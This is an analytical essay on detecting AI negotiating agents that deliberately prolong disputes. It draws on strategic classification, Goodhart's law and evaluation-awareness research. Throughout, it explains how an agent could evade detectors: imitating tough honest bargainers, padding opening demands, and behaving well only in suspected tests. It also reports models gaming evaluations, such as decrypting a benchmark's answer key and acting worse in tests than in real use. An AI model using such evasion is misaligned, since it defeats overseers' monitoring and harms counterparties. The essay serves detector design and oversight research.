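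The agent may also suspect that the offer is a test. If signing would trigger a flag that costs the retailer $10,000, signing pays only if p exceeds 87.5 percent. If the penalty is $15,000 or more, signing never pays, even if the agent is certain that the guarantee is genuine. A heavier penalty therefore makes this test less informative, because it gives a prolonger more reason not to react.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can often infer what a person believes from what they do because we have a fair idea of what they want, but with language models we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the wants. When an agent keeps stalling despite the guarantee, it may not want the storage, or it may want the storage but distrust the warehouse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026)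 cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that gaps between an agent's picture of the world and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

A change in behaviour can be misleading too. Researchers sometimes tell a model that it is or isn't being monitored and treat any difference in its behaviour as a sign of scheming. *Extending Performative Misalignment* suggests that a model may take either message as a sign that it is talking to a safety researcher, and then act like a misaligned AI. The difference would then come from trying to meet expectations, not from a hidden goal.

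Testing a copy of the agent in a simulated dispute avoids the expense of a real guarantee, but an agent that recognises the simulation loses nothing by holding firm. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if agents can pick up clues that they are being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't show which agents would also behave well elsewhere. To show that an agent can behave differently when it detects a test, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model comply perfectly when signs of evaluation were explicit, but less reliably when they were only implicit.

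*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much an agent's conduct under test can differ from its conduct in use. The limit depends on how much information the agent has about which situation it is in. Training a model to ignore such information reduced the difference in several experiments, though not consistently. A warehouse can't retrain the retailer's agent, so it would have to make the test resemble a real dispute.

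However, an agent that notices a scenario is artificial can't always defeat the test, because it has to guess what the tester is looking for before it can adjust its behaviour to suit. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that only suspects a simulation from one that works out what the tester is measuring. Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that its task might be a test, but it raised concerns about as often in those runs as in the others.

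### How much a record can reveal

An arbitrator usually can't change the situation and has only the record. There is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can use that record to detect agents that deliberately prolong a conflict.

Let h be the probability distribution of records that honest hard bargainers produce, and m the distribution for prolongers. For a given record x, the likelihood ratio m(x)/h(x) is how many times as probable that record is from a prolonger as from an honest hard bargainer. The total variation distance between h and m is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

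Every detector flags some set of records, which we can call A. Its false-positive rate is h(A), the probability that an honest party's record falls in that set. Its detection rate is m(A). The difference m(A) − h(A) can't exceed the total variation distance, because that distance is the largest such difference for any set. Therefore:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

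For any given false-positive rate, the best detector flags the records with the highest likelihood ratios, meaning those most probable under deliberate prolongation relative to honest bargaining. If a prolonger imitates honest parties perfectly, its records have the same distribution as theirs, and even the best detector, whether a human expert or software, flags it no more often than it flags them.

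To see what partial imitation achieves, suppose a detector measures concessions in points, each worth one percent of the gap between opening positions. Honest hard bargainers concede an average of 3 points a round, with a standard deviation of 2. Over 16 independent rounds, the standard deviation of the average is 2/√16, or 0.5. A threshold of about 2.18, which is 1.645 of these standard deviations below 3, flags only 5 percent of honest parties.

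In the last column below, the other side is assumed to concede 3 points a round and the parties to settle once they close the gap. Two honest parties would need about 16.7 rounds.

| Prolonger's average concession | Caught in one dispute | Caught over ten disputes | Extra rounds per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 99% | Almost 100% | 8.3 |
| 2.5 points | 26% | 94% | 1.5 |
| 2.9 points | 7% | 16% | 0.3 |
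| 3 points | 5% | 5% | 0 |

When a prolonger averages 2.5 points, the distance between its distribution and an honest party's over 16 rounds is about 0.38, so no detector with 5 percent false positives could catch more than 43 percent of these prolongers. The best such detector catches 26 percent. Raising the threshold to 2.75 would catch 69 percent but also flag 31 percent of honest parties.

Combining disputes helps a great deal because the average over ten disputes, or 160 rounds, varies much less, so the threshold can rise to 2.74 without flagging more honest parties. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the same point about distinguishing machine-written text from human writing. It shows that as long as the two aren't identical, the distance between them approaches 1 as the detector gets more samples from the same source, contrary to earlier arguments that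 detection becomes impossible as they grow similar. In one experiment, giving a detector two passages instead of one raised its score from 73 to 97 percent, on a scale where 50 percent is guessing.

But halving the gap between a prolonger's average and the honest average quadruples the data required. A prolonger that averages 2.9 points is five times closer to the honest average than one at 2.5, so catching it 94 percent of the time takes 25 times as much data, or 250 disputes. Few parties will have that many comparable disputes with the same agent.

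Assuming that rounds are independent also overstates how often the detector catches prolongers. A negotiator who made a small concession last week will often make another this week, so each new round adds less information. If 16 related rounds provide only as much information as four independent ones, the detector catches the 2.5-point prolonger 13 percent of the time and the 1-point prolonger 64 percent of the time.

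A detector can't identify a prolonger that averages exactly 3 points and varies as honest parties do, however much data it has. Such a prolonger would have to cause delay through conduct that the detector doesn't measure.

### Posing as a tougher bargainer

In this example, all honest parties concede at the same average rate. Real honest parties concede at different rates, so a prolonger can choose which of them to imitate. Economists have studied a similar choice, which they call reputational bargaining.

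*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining between two players, each of which is either rational or an obstinate type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. At the start, each rational player "picks a type to mimic". If the players' demands are incompatible, each waits for the other to give in. A player that makes any offer other than its original demand reveals that it is rational, and soon accepts roughly what its opponent demanded.

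Suppose the warehouse and an honest retailer each demand 70 percent of the $20,000 that separates their reservation values. Each could give in and take $6,000 now. Waiting a week costs a tenth of that, or $600, but brings a further $8,000 if the other side gives in. A player is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in when the other side gives in at a rate of $600/$8,000, or 7.5 percent a week. In equilibrium both give in at this rate. If each began with a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, about 22 percent of such disputes would still be open after ten weeks. Each rational player expects to gain $6,000, so delay wastes $8,000 of the $20,000 even though neither side wants it.

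Meanwhile, the probability each side assigns to the other being obstinate rises from 5 percent at the start to 11 percent after ten weeks and 22 percent after twenty. It reaches 100 percent after about forty weeks, by which time every rational player has given in.

Unlike Abreu and Gul's players, a prolonger that joins this game profits from delay, so it can hold its position for as long as it likes. The longer it does so, the more it looks like a party that can't concede.

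Abreu and Gul contrast their obstinate types with the uncertainty about costs and valuations in older models, but the two can look the same in a bargaining record. A retailer that immediately offers its true reservation value of $66,000 and never changes its offer rejects every higher price and accepts every lower one, as an obstinate type would. A prolonger that demands $66,000 can therefore pass as a party with a tough reservation value.

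Such a pose can work even when there is only a little doubt. *Reputational Bargaining* describes an earlier result by the economist Roger Myerson, in which only one player might be obstinate. If both players are patient, that player gets nearly everything the obstinate type would demand, even if the chance that it is obstinate is small. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a player who doesn't know whether a rational opponent is patient or impatient. When obstinate types never change their demands, she gets almost exactly what she would get if she knew the opponent was patient, so an impatient opponent benefits from her uncertainty.

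Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had people play Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory and found that they imitated the obstinate types. AI agents may learn to do the same without being told to, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training bargaining agents for profit made them less honest about their private information.

Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare, because rational players have less reason to wait. A long dispute is therefore more suspicious in a market where truly inflexible parties are known to be rare. But it could still involve one of those few parties, and a detector would then flag the honest party that a prolonger is most likely to imitate.

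### Does perfect imitation do any harm?

An agent that wants to prolong a conflict but behaves exactly like an honest party arguably does no harm. If a retailer's agent concedes 3 points a round, as an honest one would, it settles just as quickly, whatever its motives. On this view, a detector can succeed without catching anyone if avoiding detection requires agents to imitate honest bargaining so closely that they no longer delay settlement.

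A detector can remove most of the incentive to prolong a conflict even if it misses most of the agents that do so. Suppose each round takes a week. A prolonger that concedes 1 point a round gains 8.3 extra weeks, worth about $33,000 to the retailer. If it concedes 2.5 points a round to avoid detection, the detector catches only a quarter of such agents, but the gain falls to about $6,000.

A prolonger can imitate the toughest honest party instead of the average one. Suppose some honest retailers concede only 2 points a round because they have little room to move. With the threshold at 2.18, the detector would flag 64 percent of them. Reducing that to 5 percent would require lowering the threshold to 1.18. A prolonger could then concede 2 points a round and face the same 5 percent risk of being flagged, however many disputes the detector combined. It would gain about 3.3 weeks per dispute,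 worth $13,000. The lower threshold would also reduce the detector's chance of catching a prolonger that concedes 1 point a round from 99 percent to 64 percent.

So the harm has a limit, but the limit depends on how tough an honest party can plausibly be. Some honest parties can't settle at all. A retailer that could afford no more than $58,000 could not reach a deal with the warehouse, and might need weeks of talks to find that out before going to arbitration. A prolonger that imitated this retailer would have to leave the talks at about the same time or start to stand out, but it would have gained those weeks.

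Imitation also makes tough bargaining more common. If 20 of 1,000 honest parties concede only 2 points a round and 50 prolongers copy them, other negotiators meet 70 such opponents instead of 20. Those negotiators may well stop believing the 20 whose limits are real. A platform operator who knew how many tough bargainers to expect could notice the excess but couldn't tell which of the 70 were honest.

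The objection fails because an agent can act like some honest party without acting as an honest party would in its position. A retailer with a reservation value of $80,000 and nothing to gain from delay might well sign at $65,000. The prolonger refuses that price by behaving like a retailer that can't afford it, and the record of offers doesn't show what it can afford.

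## How the detector's measures become targets

Suppose the operator of the platform where the two companies negotiate builds a prolongation detector. The operator collects 2,000 old disputes, has investigators mark the ones that a party deliberately prolonged, and looks for conduct that distinguishes these from the rest. Small concessions turn out to be the best sign, so the operator sets a threshold and starts penalising parties that concede less.

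Agents then learn what the detector measures. The operator may have to publish the rule, somebody may leak it, or agents may work it out from who gets flagged. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a press story about a scam artist who spent several months studying which loans a phone-based lender approved, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

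Once agents that prolong conflicts know what the detector measures, they concede faster, and new disputes stop resembling the 2,000 old ones. Small concessions were a good sign of prolongation only while agents had no reason to avoid them.

### The cost of passing

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to any set of features x. Contestant sees the rule and can change x to y at a cost c(x, y). It picks the y that maximises

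f(y) − c(x, y)

A Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance. So one that already passes changes nothing, and one that fails makes the lowest-cost change that would let it pass, provided the cost is below 2. Jury tries to give as many Contestants as possible the classification that is correct for their original features.

In one example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this for admissions, parents could buy books they never read. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to any family. If the cut-off is 100, every family with more than 40 books will buy enough to get in. If the cut-off is 160, only families that already have more than 100 will do so, and the school admits the children it wanted. But many of those families have to buy books they don't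 need.

Raising the cut-off works here because books cost everyone the same. In a negotiation, the cost of passing depends on the measure and on who is trying to pass. When the warehouse concedes 3 points a round and the prolonging retailer concedes 1, the dispute lasts 25 weeks. If the retailer really conceded fast enough to raise its average to the 2.18 threshold, the dispute would last about 19 weeks and the retailer would lose $23,000 in storage savings, so it would rather pay a $10,000 penalty. Replying a day sooner, however, costs an AI agent almost nothing.

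Some measures fail before others. In the model in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), agents change whichever feature improves their score with the least effort. An agent prolonging a conflict would probably change its reply times and number of proposals first. Both may have been correlated with prolongation in the old disputes, but only because people who were stalling also tended to write late and rarely.

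Signs of misconduct stay useful for longer when the misconduct depends on them. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer can easily reword a message but can't remove a link to malware without defeating the message's purpose.

The cost of passing the detector can also change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose choice of classifier affects the future cost of gaming in ways the firm can't fully predict. With AI agents, this cost could fall quickly, because a vendor that builds an agent that passes can sell copies to anyone.

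### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the law can take effect, only one of which requires an opponent.

Regressional failure occurs because every imperfect measure contains some noise, so choosing the most extreme scores also selects for extreme noise. If half of the variation in a detector's scores is chance, a party that scores 30 points above average will typically be only 15 points above average in what the detector tracks. The worst-scoring party out of 1,000 is usually not as bad as its score suggests, even if nobody is trying to fool the detector.

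Extremal failure occurs when a measure reaches values outside the range in which anyone has studied it. In human disputes, thirty proposals may well indicate more progress than ten. Two AI agents can exchange 3,000, and past human disputes provide no evidence about how much progress that indicates.

In causal failure, the operator's intervention breaks the relationship between a measure and what it indicates. Suppose parties that are close to a deal usually start exchanging draft contracts. If the operator requires everyone to submit a draft in the first week, a draft will no longer indicate that a deal is near.

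Adversarial failure involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their simple model of the effect, the agent changes something that affects the measure but was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the measure. A bargaining agent can do this by changing its opening demand.

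*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection matters to operators. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that a hostile agent can work through any of the other mechanisms, so an operator who knows only that a failure is adversarial doesn't know what to fix.

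### Larger concessions that bring the parties no closer

So that opening demands can vary, a point is now a fixed $500 instead of a share of the opening gap. For simplicity, the warehouse asks for $75,000 throughout. The prolonging retailer opens at $45,000, 60 points away, and concedes 1 point a round. After 16 rounds it is offering $53,000, and 44 points remain.

The retailer could instead open at $33,000, 84 points away, and concede 2.5 points a round. After 16 rounds it has conceded 40 points and is again offering $53,000, with 44 points remaining. If honest parties still average 3 points a round, its chance of being flagged falls from 99 to 26 percent, even though the warehouse has received the same offer.

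A prolonger that pads its opening demand makes larger concessions without settling sooner. The earlier calculation, in which a prolonger that conceded 2.5 points a round gained only about $6,000 from delay, is therefore much less reassuring, because it assumed that larger concessions bring a settlement closer.

The operator can respond by adding the opening demand to the detector. Suppose honest retailers open 60 points away on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5, and this distance is independent of how fast they concede. The operator could set separate limits on openings and concessions, or combine them by measuring the gap that remains after 16 rounds. The table compares these options when each flags 5 percent of honest parties.

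| What the detector measures | Catches a prolonger that opens at 60 and concedes 1 | Catches a prolonger that opens at 84 and concedes 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concession | 99% | 26% |
| Average concession and opening demand, with separate limits | 98% | 17% |
| Remaining gap after 16 rounds | 83% | 83% |

Setting separate limits on concessions and openings makes the detector worse at catching the prolonger that pads its opening. To avoid flagging a larger number of honest parties, the operator has to loosen the limit on concessions, and the limit on openings ends up at 84.4 points, just beyond where this prolonger opens.

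Measuring the remaining gap works much better because a prolonger can't reduce it by moving points from its concessions to its opening demand. To lower its risk of being flagged to 5 percent, the same as an honest party's, the prolonger would have to end about 23 points away, with an offer of roughly $63,000. That is above the warehouse's reservation value of $60,000, so the warehouse might accept and end the dispute.

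With this improvement, the detector misses more of the prolongers that don't try to hide. Some honest parties start far from the other side's position and are still far from it after 16 rounds, so the operator has to tolerate fairly large gaps. The gap also depends on the other side, so a warehouse that raised its own demand could get an honest retailer flagged. The prolonger can still move the dispute to something the detector doesn't count, for example by offering a better price while demanding that the warehouse accept liability for damaged goods.

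Honest parties may adapt too. A retailer that fears being flagged has a reason to open with a lower offer, to leave more room for visible concessions. If many do this, the detector will lengthen disputes that nobody wanted to prolong.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. When such differences are common enough, the best scores come mainly from cases in which the measure is badly wrong. A detector that looks only at concessions is vulnerable to this, because an agent can open with as extreme a demand as it likes and then make large concessions.

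### Three routes to passing

An agent might work out that someone is measuring its concessions and deliberately pad its opening demand in response. This requires evaluation awareness or something close to it.

Training can teach an agent to avoid being flagged even if the agent doesn't know that a detector exists. A company might train its agent on simulated disputes and reward it for profit minus any penalties for being flagged. The agent varies its opening offers more or less at random. When it happens to open far from the other side's position and concede quickly, it keeps the storage savings and avoids the penalty, so training strengthens that habit.

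*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar effect in language models. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a model trained to score quality may learn to reward length. Optimising against its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treats active manipulation of the scores as a separate problem and considers the models in its experiments too weak to do it.

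The company can end up with agents that pad their openings even without training, if it keeps only the agents that pass. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents with different bargaining styles, of which 100 happen to open at 84 points and concede 2.5, while 900 open at 60 and concede 1. It discards every agent the detector flags. About 74 of the 100 survive, but only about 9 of the 900, so a single round of selection raises the share that pad their openings from 10 percent to nearly 90, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

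Searching an agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test could reveal deliberate planning. But if training or selection produced the conduct, the reasoning may contain no such signs, so an investigator would also need to know what the company rewarded in training and which agents it discarded.

The theory of strategic classification can be useful even for agents that don't fit its assumptions. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes that agents know the classifier perfectly and maximise their payoff exactly. Few real agents do either, but repeated training or selection can push them towards behaving as if they did.

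### Refitting the detector

When a detector stops working, its operator can collect new disputes and refit it. Prolongers then adapt to the new version, and the operator refits it again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this cycle converges.

Let θ be the detector's settings and D(θ) the distribution of disputes that occur while those settings are in use. At each step, the operator chooses θₜ₊₁ to minimize average error on disputes drawn from D(θₜ). A detector is "performatively stable" if refitting it on disputes from D(θ) leaves θ unchanged.

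Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a stable point if the error varies smoothly, the error curves upwards strongly enough around its minimum, and a small change in the settings causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge. A detector with a sharp threshold could easily break the third condition, because raising the threshold slightly may lead every prolonger to change its conduct at once.

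Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which the rule's weights never stabilise. The rule used three behaviours, and the first was the most informative but also the easiest to fake. The initial rule gave the first behaviour a weight of 3.01. People faked it, so the refitted rule gave it a weight of −0.02 and relied on the other two. People then faked those, and the next refit returned the first behaviour's weight to 3.01. The rule was still alternating between high and low weights after a thousand refits.

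Each early version had a squared error between 0.25 and 1.9 on the data used to fit it, but between about 1,500 and 4,200 in use. A rule that accounted for the faking from the start had an error of 7.27 on its training data and 6.86 in use. So an operator who judges each new detector by how well it fits past disputes could repeatedly choose the wrong one.

Reaching a stable point isn't always a success either. A stable detector is the best one for the conduct it produces, but a different detector might produce conduct that is easier to classify. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable choice and the best choice overall generally differ.

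Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful result. In the basic model, the outcome is the sum of a stable signal f*, which the predictor can't influence, multiplied by α, and the predictor's own output multiplied by β. One example is a video site. How long people watch a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the site's own prediction, because the site promotes videos that it expects people to watch. Each refit gives

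fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

where δ is a penalty on large predictions. If β is 3 and there is no penalty, the distance from the fixed point triples with every refit. If δ is 6, it shrinks to three sevenths of its previous size. With a large enough penalty, the predictor therefore converges to a multiple of the stable signal, however strong its own influence.

Refitting helps a prolongation detector only if some measured conduct remains linked to prolongation whatever the detector does. In Hardt's basic model, outcomes also respond in proportion to the prediction, whereas an agent prolonging a conflict changes the conduct that the detector measures. If the agent can copy every measured feature of an honest party, refitting cannot find a stable signal in those features.

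The operator also has to know which of the new disputes involved prolongation. If it investigates only flagged cases, the new data will label agents that prolonged disputes undetected as honest parties. The next detector will then learn to classify their conduct as normal.

### The Kenyan field experiment

An operator can instead try to predict how agents will adapt and choose a detector that will still work afterwards. Björkegren and colleagues tested this approach with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a loan.

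In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their responses gave an estimate of how hard each behaviour was to fake. By these estimates, sending ten extra texts in a week cost a participant less than 2 cents' worth of trouble, while making ten extra calls cost about 24 cents.

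In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, for instance, high earners or intelligent. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned people to a standard rule or to one that accounted for faking. They told some participants only which trait the app was predicting, and showed others the formula and a calculator for their earnings. One formula in the online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) deducted 1 shilling for every ten texts sent and added 5 for every ten calls made.

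The robust rule is based on the prediction that if a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by z units costs a person ½cz², the person will change it by β/c units. The behaviours that are easiest to fake therefore change the most. The robust version of the income rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls but cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters.

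| Rule | Typical payment error, rule secret | Typical payment error, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Across all the characteristics the app tried to guess, disclosure made the standard rule 23 percent less accurate. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard rule. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for a difference comes from the combined results.

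When participants didn't know the formula, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when they knew it. Secrecy protected the rule in these weekly challenges, but that is weak evidence that it would work against an agent that can study many decisions, as the scam artist did.

Faking is harder to correct for when some people are better at it than others. If everyone shifted their behaviour by the same amount, the rule could subtract that amount. But people at the 90th percentile of faking ability found faking twice as easy as those at the 10th, so a good score could reflect either the right characteristic or a talent for gaming. In a negotiation, an honest company with a clumsy agent could look worse than a prolonger with a skilful one.

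In simulations based on the Kenyan data, dropping every measure that is easy to fake removed useful information and sometimes made predictions worse. The robust rule, by contrast, could still use some of the information in behaviours that people could partly fake.

The experiment had two advantages that a platform operator would lack. The researchers could check the app's predictions against characteristics that participants had reported or shown in tests, whereas nobody can survey companies about whether they are prolonging a dispute. They could also measure the cost of faking by paying people to do it. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess those costs instead, the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. An operator might do better by paying AI agents to change particular kinds of conduct in simulated disputes, although the agents' costs could differ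 in real disputes.

### How this differs from adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a machine-learning system misclassify them, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a self-driving car no longer recognises. A padded opening demand similarly exploits the difference between what a classifier measures and what its designer wants to know. The stickers don't change what the sign is, but a prolonger that changes its conduct enough may end up settling the conflict.

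*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) similarly distinguishes gaming, which changes only what the classifier observes, from improvement, which also changes the underlying attribute. Agents typically choose gaming when it is easier, and according to the paper, earlier work found no way to prevent this through classifier design alone. For the retailer, padding its opening demand is gaming, and making an offer the warehouse would accept is improvement.

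The parties' interests also differ. An earlier version of the Kenyan study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), describes adversarial machine learning as the case where agents' goals are exactly opposed to the policymaker's. Hardt and colleagues reject that assumption for their problem, because a good student and a good college both gain when the student is admitted. Honest hard bargainers likewise benefit from a detector that recognises them, and some would accept some disadvantage to help it.

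A common defence against adversarial examples is to train a classifier to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. This assumes that the attacker can make only small changes. In bargaining, the size of a change is a poor measure of how much it hinders the attacker. The retailer can lower its opening demand by $12,000 and still prolong the dispute almost as easily, but raising a $59,000 offer by $2,000 would take the offer past the warehouse's reservation value and might end the dispute.

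## What current AI agents can notice, and how they bargain

An AI agent can learn to inflate its opening demand without knowing that a detector exists. To fool a detector on purpose, the agent has to recognise that somebody is testing or scoring it, infer what they are measuring, adjust its behaviour to that, and keep doing so throughout the dispute.

Researchers have observed each of the first three steps in current AI systems, mostly in coding tasks and chats. No published experiment seems to show any of them in a dispute where one side gains from delay, and there is little evidence about the fourth step in any setting.

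### Recognising a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests of AI models and some from real use, and asked leading models which ones came from tests.

The best model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On transcripts of an AI working as an agent, the best score was 0.95.

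*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the purpose was to get a useful output or to assess the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each of the three commercial model families the newest model beat the older ones.

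These figures measure how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately giving wrong answers.

The results also depend on which question the model is asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 usually answered that transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work came from a test when asked about their origin, but when asked about the motive behind them, it almost never answered that it was to measure a model's performance. A model can apparently notice that a task is artificial and still regard it as real work.

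An AI model's style can affect how much a transcript looks like a test, even when the session is real. Six models rated real sessions that different AI models had taken part in, and all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Differences between the participating models accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in the ratings, mostly because of style. On a platform that stages disputes, the AI agent used as the opponent could similarly make a dispute look more or less real.

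### What recognition is worth to a prolonger

If the platform mixes staged disputes with real ones, the prolonging retailer's agent signs at $65,000 whenever it suspects a dispute is staged, and stalls otherwise. Stalling leaves the retailer $25,000 better off than signing, so the retailer forgoes that much each time its agent mistakes a real dispute for a staged one. A more suspicious agent recognises more staged disputes but also gives up more money in real ones.

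The table shows this trade-off for the lowest and highest AUROCs that Li and colleagues found, assuming that an agent's suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread in staged and real disputes.

| Real disputes mistaken for tests | Average loss per real dispute | Tests recognised, AUROC 0.76 | Tests recognised, AUROC 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,250 | 26% | 54% |
| 20% | $5,000 | 56% | 81% |

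An agent with the best score could therefore recognise four tests in five and keep 80 percent of its gains from delay. This favours an agent that prolongs conflict if the platform runs only one test. If the platform runs ten, the agent's chance of recognising all of them is about 13 percent, assuming that recognising one doesn't help it recognise the next. The true chance is probably higher, because staged disputes from the same platform are likely to share flaws.

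An agent's ability to recognize a test matters less when a detector scores real disputes, because they contain nothing artificial to notice. The experiments on evaluation awareness are therefore mainly relevant to staged tests, such as running a copy of the agent in a simulated dispute, and much less relevant to detectors that work in the background.

A tester can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by building it from real material. OpenAI has developed a method that removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares the method's forecasts with what happened after release. Of 13 kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed a lot, the method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

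A dispute platform could do something similar with old negotiations, but it would have to invent the other side's replies from the point where the new agent takes over. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparable weakness in replays of agent tasks. Another language model simulates the responses of the agent's tools, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. More capable models are better at spotting them, so the next generation may recognize as artificial an environment that earlier models took to be real.

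### Noticing without being asked

The retailer's agent has to consider, without being asked, whether the dispute is real. Models differ greatly in how often they do this.

Snorkel AI (2026), which makes data and benchmarks for AI, looked for signs of awareness while agents worked on 50 of its software tasks. It found them in 49 percent of trials with Claude Fable 5, 16.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.8, 6 percent with Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Agents that showed these signs often looked for ways to cheat, usually by searching for an existing solution instead of writing one.

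A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Li and colleagues point out that models which don't reason in writing mention evaluations less than 1 percent of the time, though they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. So the 2 percent figure for GPT-5.5 may mean that it rarely suspected a test or that it rarely wrote down its suspicion.

Newer models also seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Training can also increase this awareness within a single model. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being in an evaluation in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent by the end.

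*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, rather than about the task itself. According to Li and colleagues, metagaming appeared in OpenAI's o3 purely from training to improve the model's abilities. A company that trains its bargaining agent on thousands of scored negotiations might therefore unintentionally teach it to think about scoring.

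In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari summarises Anthropic's 2026 risk report. The company accepts that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that they may also understand better than researchers think how people monitor them. The second possibility is closer to the retailer's situation, because a platform that scores real disputes is monitoring agents rather than testing them.

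### Guessing what the test measures

An agent that recognizes a test still has to work out what would count as passing. Needham and colleagues found that models could identify a test's purpose far more often than chance, both when choosing from a list of options and when giving open-ended answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested without anyone asking it to check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model was searching the web for the answer to a difficult question when it became suspicious of the question's odd structure. It identified the benchmark the question came from, found a copy online, and wrote code to decrypt all 1,266 answers. Anthropic called this the first documented case of a model identifying and solving an evaluation without knowing beforehand which one it was in.

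An agent in a dispute has no answer key to decrypt, but with web access it could find a platform's published rules or reports of past penalties in much the same way. This information would help it more than a general suspicion that someone was watching.

The most informative study of such guesses is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The real-use cases were similar decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to the news site Infobae.

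All six models behaved worse in tests than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases included a remark that the model was being evaluated.

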